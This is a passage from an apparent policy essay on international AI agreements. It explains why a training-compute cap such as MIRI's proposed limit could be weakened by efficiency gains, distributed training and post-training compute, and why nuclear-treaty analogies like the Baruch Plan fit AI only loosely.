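A computing limit could become ineffective as training methods improve, even if it were perfectly monitored. If training efficiency tripled every year for five years, a run at MIRI's limit would produce a model that would once have required 243 times as many calculations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary businesses and researchers.

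Developers can also spread training across many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² calculations, or 6 per cent of MIRI's limit. If a state kept 1,000 groups of 15 chips, each group just below the size at which monitoring begins, and linking them over the internet halved their speed, together they could reach the limit in about three days. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, so the agreement would depend on someone having counted the small groups too.

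A cap on training would also miss some improvements made afterwards. Companies now improve models by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing what worked. Much of this computing looks like normal use, and a state could claim it was. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem also makes it more capable without further training.

These routes make a limit less reliable, but not useless. Splitting up a run makes it slower and more expensive, and the largest runs still need hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit would probably hold back the most expensive projects for a few years, while smaller projects gradually matched what those projects had already achieved.

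### Using nuclear history with care

Many proposals for AI agreements begin with nuclear history, partly because nuclear treaties are the best-known attempt to control a dangerous technology. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found in *Analogies at War* (1992) that American leaders debating Vietnam in 1965 chose historical parallels for their surface resemblance and kept using them after colleagues pointed out differences. AI and nuclear weapons also resemble each other on the surface, since both frighten people and involve a race between great powers.

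Proposals also tend to cite treaties that were signed. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines one that was never signed, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority. It found that radical plans for international control can attract broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. The United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A country with a lead in AI and a country trying to catch up could reach the same impasse over chips.

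The nuclear system also relies on the amount of uranium needed for one weapon, which hardly changes. IAEA inspectors can plan their visits around how long a state would need to divert that much. Nobody can give an equivalent number of chips for AI, and any number chosen this year would be too high a few years later.
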